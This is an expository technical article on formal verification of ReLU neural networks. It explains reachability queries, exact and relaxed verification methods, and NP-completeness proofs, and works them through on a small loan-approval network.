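# Neural network verifiers for reachability and their use in generating explanations

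## What question does a neural network verifier answer?

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about trained neural networks. Ordinary evaluation runs a network on a sample of inputs and counts its mistakes, whereas a verifier is a program that reasons about every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody has tried. Most of this work is aimed at safety. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest between verifiers in which one set of problems concerns 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers have since also used verifiers to explain a network's decisions to the people affected by them. In both uses, the question is whether any input in a given set can produce a given kind of output.

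The question a verifier answers has to be narrow. Bollig (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a neural network. Other properties are easier to state exactly, for example that small changes to a picture do not change its classification.

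### The network

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each layer takes a vector x and computes f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and f is a fixed function. In the networks considered here, f is the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), in every hidden layer, and the output layer computes only Ax + b.

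Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron with weighted input z. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, call a ReLU neuron active when z is zero or more and inactive when z is negative. An active neuron outputs z, and an inactive one outputs 0. The network is difficult to analyse because neurons can switch between these two states. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, which is easy to analyse.

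It can be hard to tell what function even a tiny network computes. Bollig gives a network with three hidden neurons and weights that are all 1, 0 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. With weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, the same architecture maps the input (3, 2) to 3.049, and its function is much less clear.

The following network has two hidden neurons and is small enough to work through by hand:

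N(x1, x2) = y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5, with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

Suppose a bank uses this network to screen loan applications. The two inputs are facts about the applicant, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the bank accepts the application when y ≥ 0. The weights were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and don't represent a realistic lending policy. For an applicant with x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.6, the first neuron's weighted input is 0.3 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.1 and the second's is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Both are negative, so both neurons output 0. Only the constant remains, so y = −0.5 and the bank rejects the application.

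### The reachability query

A user must give a verifier a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The simplest input set is a box, in which each input ranges over its own interval. For example, the loan network is defined on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1].

Another common choice is a norm ball, the set of all points within some distance of a given point. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual ways to measure that distance: the sum of the changes to the inputs (L1), the straight-line distance (L2) and the largest single change (L∞). An L∞ ball is a box. For example, the points within L∞ distance 0.1 of (0.3, 0.6) fill the box [0.2, 0.4] × [0.5, 0.7].

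A box need not be centred on a data point. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the inputs are numerical encodings of sentences, and each box is the smallest that contains the encodings of many rewordings of the same sentence. In another, for control systems, the box covers every state the system is allowed to be in.

The output condition is usually one or more linear inequalities, such as y ≥ 0 for the loan network, or y1 ≥ y2 for a network that scores two classes. Comparing two outputs is no harder than checking one against a threshold. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) add a final node that computes the difference of the two outputs, then check only its sign.

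Given a network N, an input set X and an output set Y, the reachability query is whether there is an x in X such that N(x) is in Y. Sälzer and Lange study this as a formal decision problem in which linear inequalities describe both sets, and they prove it NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. They explain that the name comes from software verification, where reachability means that a program can get from a valid starting state to a given later state, possibly by a long path. In a network, the number of layers fixes the length of the path, but the continuous range of possible values makes the problem hard.

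Some authors use "reachability" for the larger task of computing the output reachable set, which Huang and colleagues define as the set of all outputs N(x) for x in X. Several tools are designed to compute this set or a close approximation of it. The query is only whether the reachable set has a point in common with Y. For the loan network, the reachable set is an interval. Computing it means finding both ends, whereas answering the query with Y given by y ≥ 0 only requires determining whether the interval extends as far as 0. The query avoids more work when there are more outputs, because the reachable set of a ReLU network can consist of a great many flat-sided pieces. A single point in both the reachable set and Y is enough to answer yes. A simpler, larger set that contains every possible output and does not overlap Y is enough to answer no.

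Marzari and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much of the input set is unsafe. Two networks can get the same answer even if one has forbidden inputs only in a tiny corner of the set and the other has them over most of it. Finding all the safe regions is even harder, so the researchers approximate them.

### Checking a property by asking for its violation

A safety requirement is met when the network's output is acceptable for every input x in X. A reachability query checks whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. To check the requirement, the user therefore lets Y be the set of unacceptable outputs. The requirement holds if no input in X leads to Y.

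Marzari and colleagues give a toy example. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output y should never be negative. The query is whether any input gives y < 0. The input (1, 0) does, so the requirement fails.

The collision-avoidance networks are larger but work the same way. Each has 300 hidden neurons, takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and outputs five scores, the lowest of which determines the advice. A requirement might be that the network never advises a particular turn when the other aircraft is in a certain region. The query is then whether any state in that region gives the forbidden turn the lowest score.

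Researchers most often check local robustness, which requires every input within a given distance of a point to receive the same classification as the point. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a network with K classes, where f_i(x) is the score of class i on input x. The network is robust with radius ε at an input x0 with correct class c if, for every x within L∞ distance ε of x0, f_c(x) exceeds f_i(x) for every other class i. A violation is an x within that distance at which at least one other class scores at least as high as c. The output condition for a violation therefore consists of K − 1 alternatives joined by "or", which the user can put into one query or check one at a time.

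Sometimes only one of the alternative classes matters. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) use the example of a traffic-sign classifier. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, so they check the network's resistance to the first error.

For the rejected applicant at (0.3, 0.6), checking local robustness with radius 0.1 means asking whether any point in [0.2, 0.4] × [0.5, 0.7] gives y ≥ 0. If none does, the rejection is robust at that radius. This result applies only to that point and radius, and the rejection could still be wrong.

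### Sat, unsat and unknown

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which gives a standard query language its formal meaning, defines a query as satisfiable if some assignment of values to the inputs makes all its conditions true together, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. If the verifier establishes that the query is satisfiable, it returns sat and the input it found, called the witness, or a counterexample when the query describes a violation. If it establishes that the query is unsatisfiable, it returns unsat. If it can establish neither, it returns unknown or runs out of time, which are equivalent for the user.

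A sat answer is much easier to check than an unsat answer, because anyone can run the network on the witness and see whether the output meets the condition. When two tools disagree, the competition therefore requires the one that answered sat to produce a witness that works. An unsat answer comes with no such input, so the user has to trust the reasoning behind it.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verifiers from a safety perspective. A verifier is sound if its unsat answers are always correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query with sat or unsat. Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, since a program that always answers unknown is sound and one that always answers unsat is complete by this definition. The competition's scoring reflects the greater harm of a wrong answer. A correct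 answer earns 10 points, unknown earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every output, and return unsat if the range contains no violations. If the range is too wide, it may include violating outputs that the network can never produce. The method then ends in what *FAME* (2026), a work on verified explanations, calls a "don't know" state, even though the property may hold.

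Complete methods can also fail to answer, because a query may need more time than is available. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness queries about image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it left 2,994 undecided, or about 5%.

Testing cannot replace an unsat answer, because a box contains infinitely many points and no finite list of tests covers it. Random sampling can support a statistical claim, however. Marzari and colleagues use the classical result that if n random points from the input set all satisfy a property, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ at least a fraction R of the set satisfies it. For a thousand successful tests and 99% confidence, R is about 0.995, so nearly half a percent of the set could still violate the property. Unsat corresponds to R = 1, for which the formula gives zero confidence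 however large n is.

A deliberate search finds violations better than random sampling does, but it cannot show that there are none. To demonstrate this, Zhou and colleagues trained small networks to misclassify chosen points while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. They then attacked the networks with a standard method that starts at a random point and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most favours a wrong classification. They allowed it 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and also ran a second suite of attacks. Together, the attacks missed 206 of the planted counterexamples across 26 networks. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, in search regions that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction.

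SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, uses sampling and optimisation and returns unsat when the outputs it has found appear to rule out a violation. Its developer accurately describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since sampling finds only some of the outputs the network can produce.

### When the user wants a witness

Huang and colleagues mention loan decisions as an example of what an AI system should be able to explain. One form of explanation, the counterfactual explanation, tells the applicant what would have had to be different to get the loan. For example, a bank that turns down a woman who earns 30,000 a year might tell her, "With an income of 34,000 and everything else the same, you would have received the loan." Her actual application is the factual input, and the altered application, which the network would accept, is the counterfactual. Wang and colleagues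 describe such explanations as answers to "if-only" questions.

In this form, the request is already a reachability query. The input set covers the changes the applicant is willing or able to consider. For example, her income may rise while her age stays the same. The output condition is acceptance. If the verifier returns sat, its witness is a counterfactual. If the applicant at (0.3, 0.6) could change both inputs freely, the query is whether any point in [0, 1] × [0, 1] gives y ≥ 0. The first witness a verifier returns may be far from her current circumstances, so finding a useful counterfactual takes more searching.

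Unsat is also informative here, because it means that no change in the set would have secured the loan. An applicant may well want to know this before she spends a year trying. Wang and colleagues call this type of explanation a semifactual, meaning that it states that a decision stands "even if" certain features change. A semifactual about all small changes to an input is a statement of local robustness.

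The safety engineer and the applicant can submit the same query, with the same network, box around (0.3, 0.6) and condition y ≥ 0. The engineer wants decisions that do not flip when an input is slightly off, and so hopes there is no witness. The applicant hopes for a witness close to her present circumstances, because it would show her the easiest way to get the loan.

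## How can reachability be decided exactly, and why is it hard?

A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches between on (active) and off (inactive). An exact method can therefore assume a state for every neuron, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat this for the next combination of states, called an on/off pattern.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, write out the constraints that each assumption adds. Let z be a neuron's weighted input and h its output. If the neuron is on, then z ≥ 0 and h = z. If it is off, then z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Both cases allow z = 0, where they give the same output. Once every neuron has a state, the whole query consists of linear equations and inequalities. Finding values that satisfy them all is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no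 faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the linear program for at least one pattern has a solution, the query is sat and the solution contains a witness. Otherwise, the query is unsat.

Each neuron has two states, so n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns. Only unstable neurons count towards n. A neuron is unstable if its weighted input can be either negative or positive within the input set. A stable neuron stays in one state throughout the set, so it needs only one case. For the loan applicant at (0.3, 0.6) and a radius of 0.1, the second neuron's weighted input x1 − x2 lies between −0.5 and −0.1, so this neuron is always off. The first neuron's weighted input ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, which leaves two cases. The output is at most −0.4 in both, so the rejection is robust at that radius.

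At radius 0.3 the box grows to [0, 0.6] × [0.3, 0.9]. The first weighted input now runs from −0.7 to 0.5 and the second from −0.9 to 0.3. Both neurons are unstable, so there are four linear programs to solve.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Largest y in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1.5 | 0, at (0.6, 0.9) |
| off | on | x1 − x2 − 0.5 | −0.2, at (0.6, 0.3) |
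| on | on | 2x1 − 1.5 | −0.3, for example at (0.6, 0.5) |

All four patterns occur in the box, but only "first on, second off" allows acceptance, y ≥ 0. Acceptance then requires x1 + x2 to be at least 1.5, and the corner (0.6, 0.9) is the only point in the box that satisfies this. The query is therefore sat with that corner as its only witness, and it is unsat at any smaller radius.

Four linear programs are easy to solve, but an aircraft network with 300 hidden neurons could need 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This is an upper bound, since many patterns may be impossible. For example, in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 100 lines cut a square into at most 5,051 pieces. With more inputs, the number of possible patterns grows much faster, so exact methods need a way to avoid trying them one by one.

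### SMT solving with late splits

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers are general-purpose programs that decide whether logical formulas about numbers can be true. A user can tell such a solver that each ReLU is either on, with h = z, or off, with h = 0. The solver may then have to check the combinations of these choices one at a time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found this practical only for very small networks. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in which an SMT solver might never finish on a network of about 20 neurons.

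Reluplex puts off the choices for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and ensures that the linear equations always hold, but it lets some values temporarily fall outside their bounds. It then corrects these one at a time, adjusting other variables to keep the equations true. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the weighted input and one for the output, and also lets the output temporarily differ from what the activation function would give for that input.

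On the loan query at radius 0.3, a run could go like this:

1. At the factual input both neurons output 0 and y = −0.5, which is below the required 0. Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5, and y becomes 0.
2. The first neuron's weighted input is still −0.1, which does not match an output of 0.5. Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The two inputs must now add up to 1.5, and with x2 still at 0.6 this pushes x1 to 0.9, above its limit of 0.6.
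3. Reluplex lowers x1 to 0.6, and x2 rises to 0.9 to keep the sum. The second neuron's weighted input is −0.3 and its output is 0, so they agree.

Every condition now holds, and (0.6, 0.9) is the witness. The run never had to assume a state for either neuron.

Such repairs can also repeat in a cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits on the neuron when the count reaches five, trying one state and then, if that leads to a contradiction, the other. A split also narrows the range of other variables, which can fix the states of more neurons. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the states of all the rest. Reluplex also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them, so if the fifth of eight nested splits produced a conflict, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

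Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight satisfiable queries about the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, in at most 93 seconds each. Of four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three queries within about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones that required splitting.

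Reluplex was still slow on harder queries. It took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total to prove one property for 41 of the aircraft networks, and it timed out on four more. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47, far below the number of neurons, 300. In the 2026 competition, however, three tools settled all 186 queries about the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes per query.

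Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, builds on the same approach. NeuralSAT, which Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 entrants, also takes its search method from SMT solvers. It uses conflict-driven clause learning, recording combinations of choices that led to a contradiction so that it does not try them again.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. To express a query in this form, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If l and u are lower and upper bounds on the weighted input z, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

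h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. The third becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the last becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds because z is never below l. Each value of a thus makes one of these two inequalities redundant. The constants l and u are called big-M coefficients, after the large number M that simpler versions use for both.

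For the loan network at radius 0.3, the bounds give

h1 ≤ 0.5·a1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 0.7·(1 − a1) for the first neuron, and

h2 ≤ 0.3·a2 and h2 ≤ z2 + 0.9·(1 − a2) for the second.

The rest of the program consists of the other two inequalities for each neuron, the definitions of z1 and z2, the box, and the condition h1 + h2 − 0.5 ≥ 0. Its only solution has a1 = 1, a2 = 0 and the inputs (0.6, 0.9). Instead of using a fixed radius, a solver can minimise the distance from the factual input. For this applicant, the minimum is 0.3.

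Stable neurons need no binary variable because their state is already known. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that the number of free binary variables therefore equals the number of unstable neurons. The solver usually starts with a relaxation in which each binary variable a can take any value between 0 and 1, and splits on these variables only if the relaxation does not settle the query.

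Any valid bounds l and u give the right answer, but loose ones slow the solver down and make stable neurons look unstable. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits by asking whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could alter the classification. When they computed the bounds for the small box around each image, a query took 3.5 seconds on average and the solver explored about two cases. With bounds computed for all possible images, the same query took an average of 58 seconds and about 650 cases. With tight bounds, they could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, mainly because they could show that a large fraction of these were stable.

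The method also needs finite bounds to start from. Sälzer and Lange note that these are guaranteed in general only if the query limits every input. A query about a loan application can do this, since features such as age and income have natural limits.

### Star sets

A third group of tools computes the whole reachable set piece by piece, instead of searching for one solution. They store each piece as a star set, which has a centre c, direction vectors v1, v2, … called generators, and linear constraints on coefficients α1, α2, …. The star set contains every point c + α1v1 + α2v2 + … whose coefficients satisfy the constraints.

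The box around the applicant is a star with centre (0.3, 0.6), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients between −0.3 and 0.3. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the exact algorithm, which alternates between two steps.

The first step applies a layer's weights and biases. In the loan network, this moves the centre to (−0.1, −0.3), the pair of weighted inputs at the factual input, and changes the generators to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The constraints on the coefficients stay the same.

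The second step applies the ReLUs one neuron at a time. The first neuron's weighted input is −0.1 + α1 + α2, which can have either sign, so the algorithm splits the star in two. One part gets the extra constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0.1 and is otherwise unchanged. The other gets α1 + α2 ≤ 0.1, and its first coordinate becomes 0. The second neuron then splits each part according to whether α1 − α2 is above or below 0.3.

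The output layer turns the four stars into four sets of outputs. "Both off" gives the single value −0.5, "first on, second off" gives [−0.5, 0], "first off, second on" gives [−0.5, −0.2], and "both on" gives [−0.5, −0.3]. Their union, [−0.5, 0], is the reachable set. It meets the condition y ≥ 0 only at y = 0, where α1 = α2 = 0.3. The same coefficients describe the input, so these values give the input (0.6, 0.9). *NNV* (2020), a tool based on star sets, can use this method to construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property, whereas the other two methods normally return a single witness.

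Other descriptions of flat-sided sets would also work, but stars make both steps quick to compute. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a linear layer changes only the generators, while fixing the neurons' states only adds constraints. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact star-set analysis of the aircraft networks was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, and over 70 times faster than an earlier method from the star-set developers that used ordinary polyhedra.

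The method's weakness is that each split can double the number of stars. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends the method to images, therefore also offers an approximate version that doesn't split. In the 2026 competition, NNV first looked for a counterexample by simulation, then tried approximations, and turned to exact analysis only if those failed. Another star-set tool, nnenum, also uses several levels of approximation while remaining complete.

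### Why no known method is fast on every query

All three methods may have to split on every unstable neuron, and the number of cases can double with each split. Complexity theory suggests that no method can always avoid this kind of growth. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

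In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a proof that reachability is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agree with the conclusion but found errors in both parts of the proof, the one showing that reachability is in NP and the one showing that it is NP-hard.

Showing that reachability is in NP requires a short proof of each sat answer that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues use the witness, which is easy to check, but it is a list of real numbers, and they don't show that some witness must have a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per neuron and leaves the checker only one linear program to solve. This also fills the gap in the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose description is of polynomial length, so every satisfiable query has a witness that is short enough.

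For the other half, they show that a fast method for reachability would also solve 3-SAT, a problem long known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. One of their examples is

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

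The proof translates any such formula into a network and a query that is sat exactly when the formula can be true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and consists of small building blocks called gadgets:

- **Not:** 1 − x.
- **Or:** 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 0 if p, q and r are all 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1, however many of the three are 1.
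- **And:** the sum of the clauses' outputs, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause outputs 1.

These gadgets work as intended only when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The query cannot demand this directly, because any linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow every number in between. A fourth gadget therefore computes

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query requires every bool gadget to output 0 and the "and" gadget to output the number of clauses, which is 3 in the example. Any witness therefore corresponds to a true/false assignment that satisfies the formula.

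The bool gadget corrects an earlier one by Katz and colleagues, who used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test, including x = 2ε, which gives 0. Katz and colleagues had believed that only values within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. The error breaks the translation because, if every input is 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and every "or" gadget outputs 1, so the query is sat even for formulas that can never be true. Katz and colleagues later repaired the gadget differently in an extended version of their article, but that version still had the gap in the first half of the proof.

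### Hardness in very simple networks

One might hope that only unusual networks are hard, but Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer is enough. For a formula with k variables and m clauses, they combine the gadgets into one output:

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ adds up the three terms of clause j, with 1 − x in place of x for a negated variable. When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most k/2, and it reaches k/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is then 0 only if every clause is true. The output therefore equals k/2 exactly when the inputs encode a solution.

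The example formula has four variables and three clauses, so its network has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 hidden neurons, and the query is whether y can equal 2. It can, if X1 and X2 are true and the other two variables are false. Since y can never exceed k/2, the condition y ≥ k/2 is equivalent to y = k/2. The hard queries can therefore have the same form as the loan query, with a box of inputs, one hidden layer and one threshold on the output.

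This proof uses only "simple" conditions on inputs and outputs, meaning that each inequality involves one variable. Reachability also remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational numbers c and d, although the construction needs more layers. If the query may also contain inequalities that link several variables, the problem is NP-hard even when the only values are −c and c. Training a network to use only a few distinct weights therefore does not make verification easy in general.

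If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a verifier can decide reachability in polynomial time by trying every activation pattern, however many inputs the network has. This is practical only when the limit is low, because each additional unstable neuron can double the work.

### What this means for networks in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every exact method will be slow on some queries, but a given query on a trained network may still be easy. The proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, with every hidden neuron unstable. A trained network with a small input box can be very different, as Tjeng and colleagues found.

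Verifiers can solve some 3-SAT problems encoded as networks. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer, using gadgets inspired by those in *Reluplex*. Half of the formulas are satisfiable and half are not, and the organisers know which in advance. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all 100 correctly. The star-set tools did worse. NNV found a witness for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the others unsatisfiable, and nnenum solved 31 of the 100. Random formulas of this size are easy for dedicated 3-SAT solvers, so the benchmark doesn't show how verifiers would perform on hard ones.

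NNV's results also reflect that a sat answer always has a short proof, whereas no known kind of proof is always short for unsat. Sälzer and Lange note that showing a property holds for all inputs is complete for co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. In the worst case, an exact method may have to rule out exponentially many cases before answering unsat.

The number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how long a query will take. Another of the competition's benchmarks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. The rewriting doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify.

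## How do today's verifiers avoid checking every case?

An exact method may need a separate linear program for every on/off pattern of the unstable neurons. Most current verifiers start with a bound on the output that covers all the patterns at once. If the bound rules out the output in question, the answer is unsat and the verifier doesn't need to check the patterns individually. Otherwise, it splits the query into cases, bounds each one, and keeps splitting only those that are still undecided.

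With the radius changed to 0.28, the box around the earlier loan applicant at (0.3, 0.6) is [0.02, 0.58] × [0.32, 0.88]. The query is whether any point in the box gives y ≥ 0. The nearest accepted point is at distance 0.3, so the right answer is unsat, but a verifier still has to prove it.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method computes an interval for every value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b and its inputs x lie between l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Then

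W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ z ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU never decreases, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. For the loan network, this gives

z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, between 0.02 + 0.32 − 1 = −0.66 and 0.58 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.46,

z2 = x1 − x2, between 0.02 − 0.88 = −0.86 and 0.58 − 0.32 = 0.26.

The neurons' outputs h1 and h2 are therefore at most 0.46 and 0.26, so y is at most 0.46 + 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.22. Since 0.22 is above 0, this bound does not settle the query.

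Interval arithmetic takes about two operations for each operation of the network itself, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024). However, intervals lose the relations between values. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for x − x, which is always 0. Similarly, in the loan network, the intervals allow the first neuron to reach 0.46 while the second reaches 0.26, but no applicant can produce both values because the first requires x2 = 0.88 and the second requires x2 = 0.32.

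### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation keeps track of how each neuron's output h depends on its weighted input z. For an unstable neuron with z between l and u, it uses three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These constraints enclose a triangle on a graph of h against z. The ReLU function runs along the two lower sides, and the upper side joins its endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u). The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle if its binary variable may take any value between 0 and 1.

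In the loan network u − l is 1.12 for both neurons, so the upper sides are

h1 ≤ 0.46(z1 + 0.66)/1.12 and h2 ≤ 0.26(z2 + 0.86)/1.12.

Under these constraints, a linear program finds that y is largest at (0.58, 0.88). There z1 = 0.46 and z2 = −0.30, which allows h1 = 0.46 and h2 = 0.26 × 0.56/1.12 = 0.13. The bound is 0.46 + 0.13 − 0.5 = 0.09. This is better than 0.22, because both neurons are now computed for the same applicant, but it still doesn't decide the query. In the real network, the second neuron is off at that point and y is −0.04.

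### Backward bound propagation

Linear programs become expensive for large networks and are hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids them by bounding each unstable neuron between just two lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a slope α between 0 and 1.

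CROWN starts from the output and works back to the input, carrying along one linear expression that bounds y. At a ReLU layer, it replaces each h with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on y, it takes the upper line if h has a positive coefficient and the lower line if the coefficient is negative. At a linear layer, it substitutes the definition of z. For the loan network the calculation goes as follows:

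1. The output is y = h1 + h2 − 0.5. Both coefficients are positive, so both neurons get their upper lines.
2. This gives y ≤ 0.411(z1 + 0.66) + 0.232(z2 + 0.86) − 0.5.
3. Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2 gives y ≤ 0.643x1 + 0.179x2 − 0.44.

The maximum of a linear function a·x + c over an L∞ ball with centre x0 and radius ε is

a·x0 + ε(|a1| + |a2| + …) + c.

Here that is 0.30 + 0.23 − 0.44 = 0.09, the same as the linear program's answer, without any optimisation.

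In a deeper network, CROWN also needs the limits l and u for the neurons in later layers. It gets them by treating each of these neurons as an output and running the same procedure. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid by choosing lines above and below the curve.

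### Choosing the slopes

The bound is valid for every α between 0 and 1, but some values make it much tighter than others. The choice of α affects the lower bound on y but not the upper bound above, because both neurons used their upper lines there. With both slopes at 1, the lower bound is y ≥ 2x1 − 1.5, which can be as low as −1.46. With both at 0, it is y ≥ −0.5, and −0.5 is the true minimum.

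A large network has a slope to choose for every unstable neuron. CROWN sets them by a quick rule of thumb, whereas α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, searches for good values. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound on an output f, α-CROWN looks for

max over α of (min over x in X of L(x, α)).

For the loan query, f would be −y. The inner minimum has a formula like the one above, so the program can compute how the bound changes with each slope and improve all the slopes together by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time, since every intermediate result is a valid bound.

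If the limits l and u are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can do better when the limits are allowed to change, because the limits in later layers depend on the slopes in earlier ones. Improving a slope can then shrink the triangles in later layers. A linear program has to treat the limits as constants, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

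### Branch and bound

When the bound is inconclusive, most verifiers turn to branch and bound. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the algorithm in a simple form. It keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original query, and treats each case as follows:

1. Attack: search for a witness. If there is one, stop and return sat.
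2. Bound: compute a bound on the output. If it rules out the condition, close the case.
3. Split: otherwise, divide the case in two and add both parts to the list.

When the list is empty, the answer is unsat.

For the loan query, attacks find nothing and the first bound is 0.09. Suppose the verifier now splits on the second neuron. If this neuron is off, h2 = 0 and

y ≤ 0.46 − 0.5 = −0.04.

If it is on, h2 = x1 − x2 exactly, and only the first neuron still needs its upper line:

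y ≤ 0.411(x1 + x2 − 0.34) + (x1 − x2) − 0.5.

This expression grows with x1 and falls with x2, so its maximum is at (0.58, 0.32). At that point, h1 is at most 0.46 × 0.56/1.12 = 0.23 and h2 = 0.26, so y ≤ 0.23 + 0.26 − 0.5 = −0.01. Both bounds are below 0, so the query is unsat. The verifier checked two cases instead of four patterns and never fixed the state of the first neuron.

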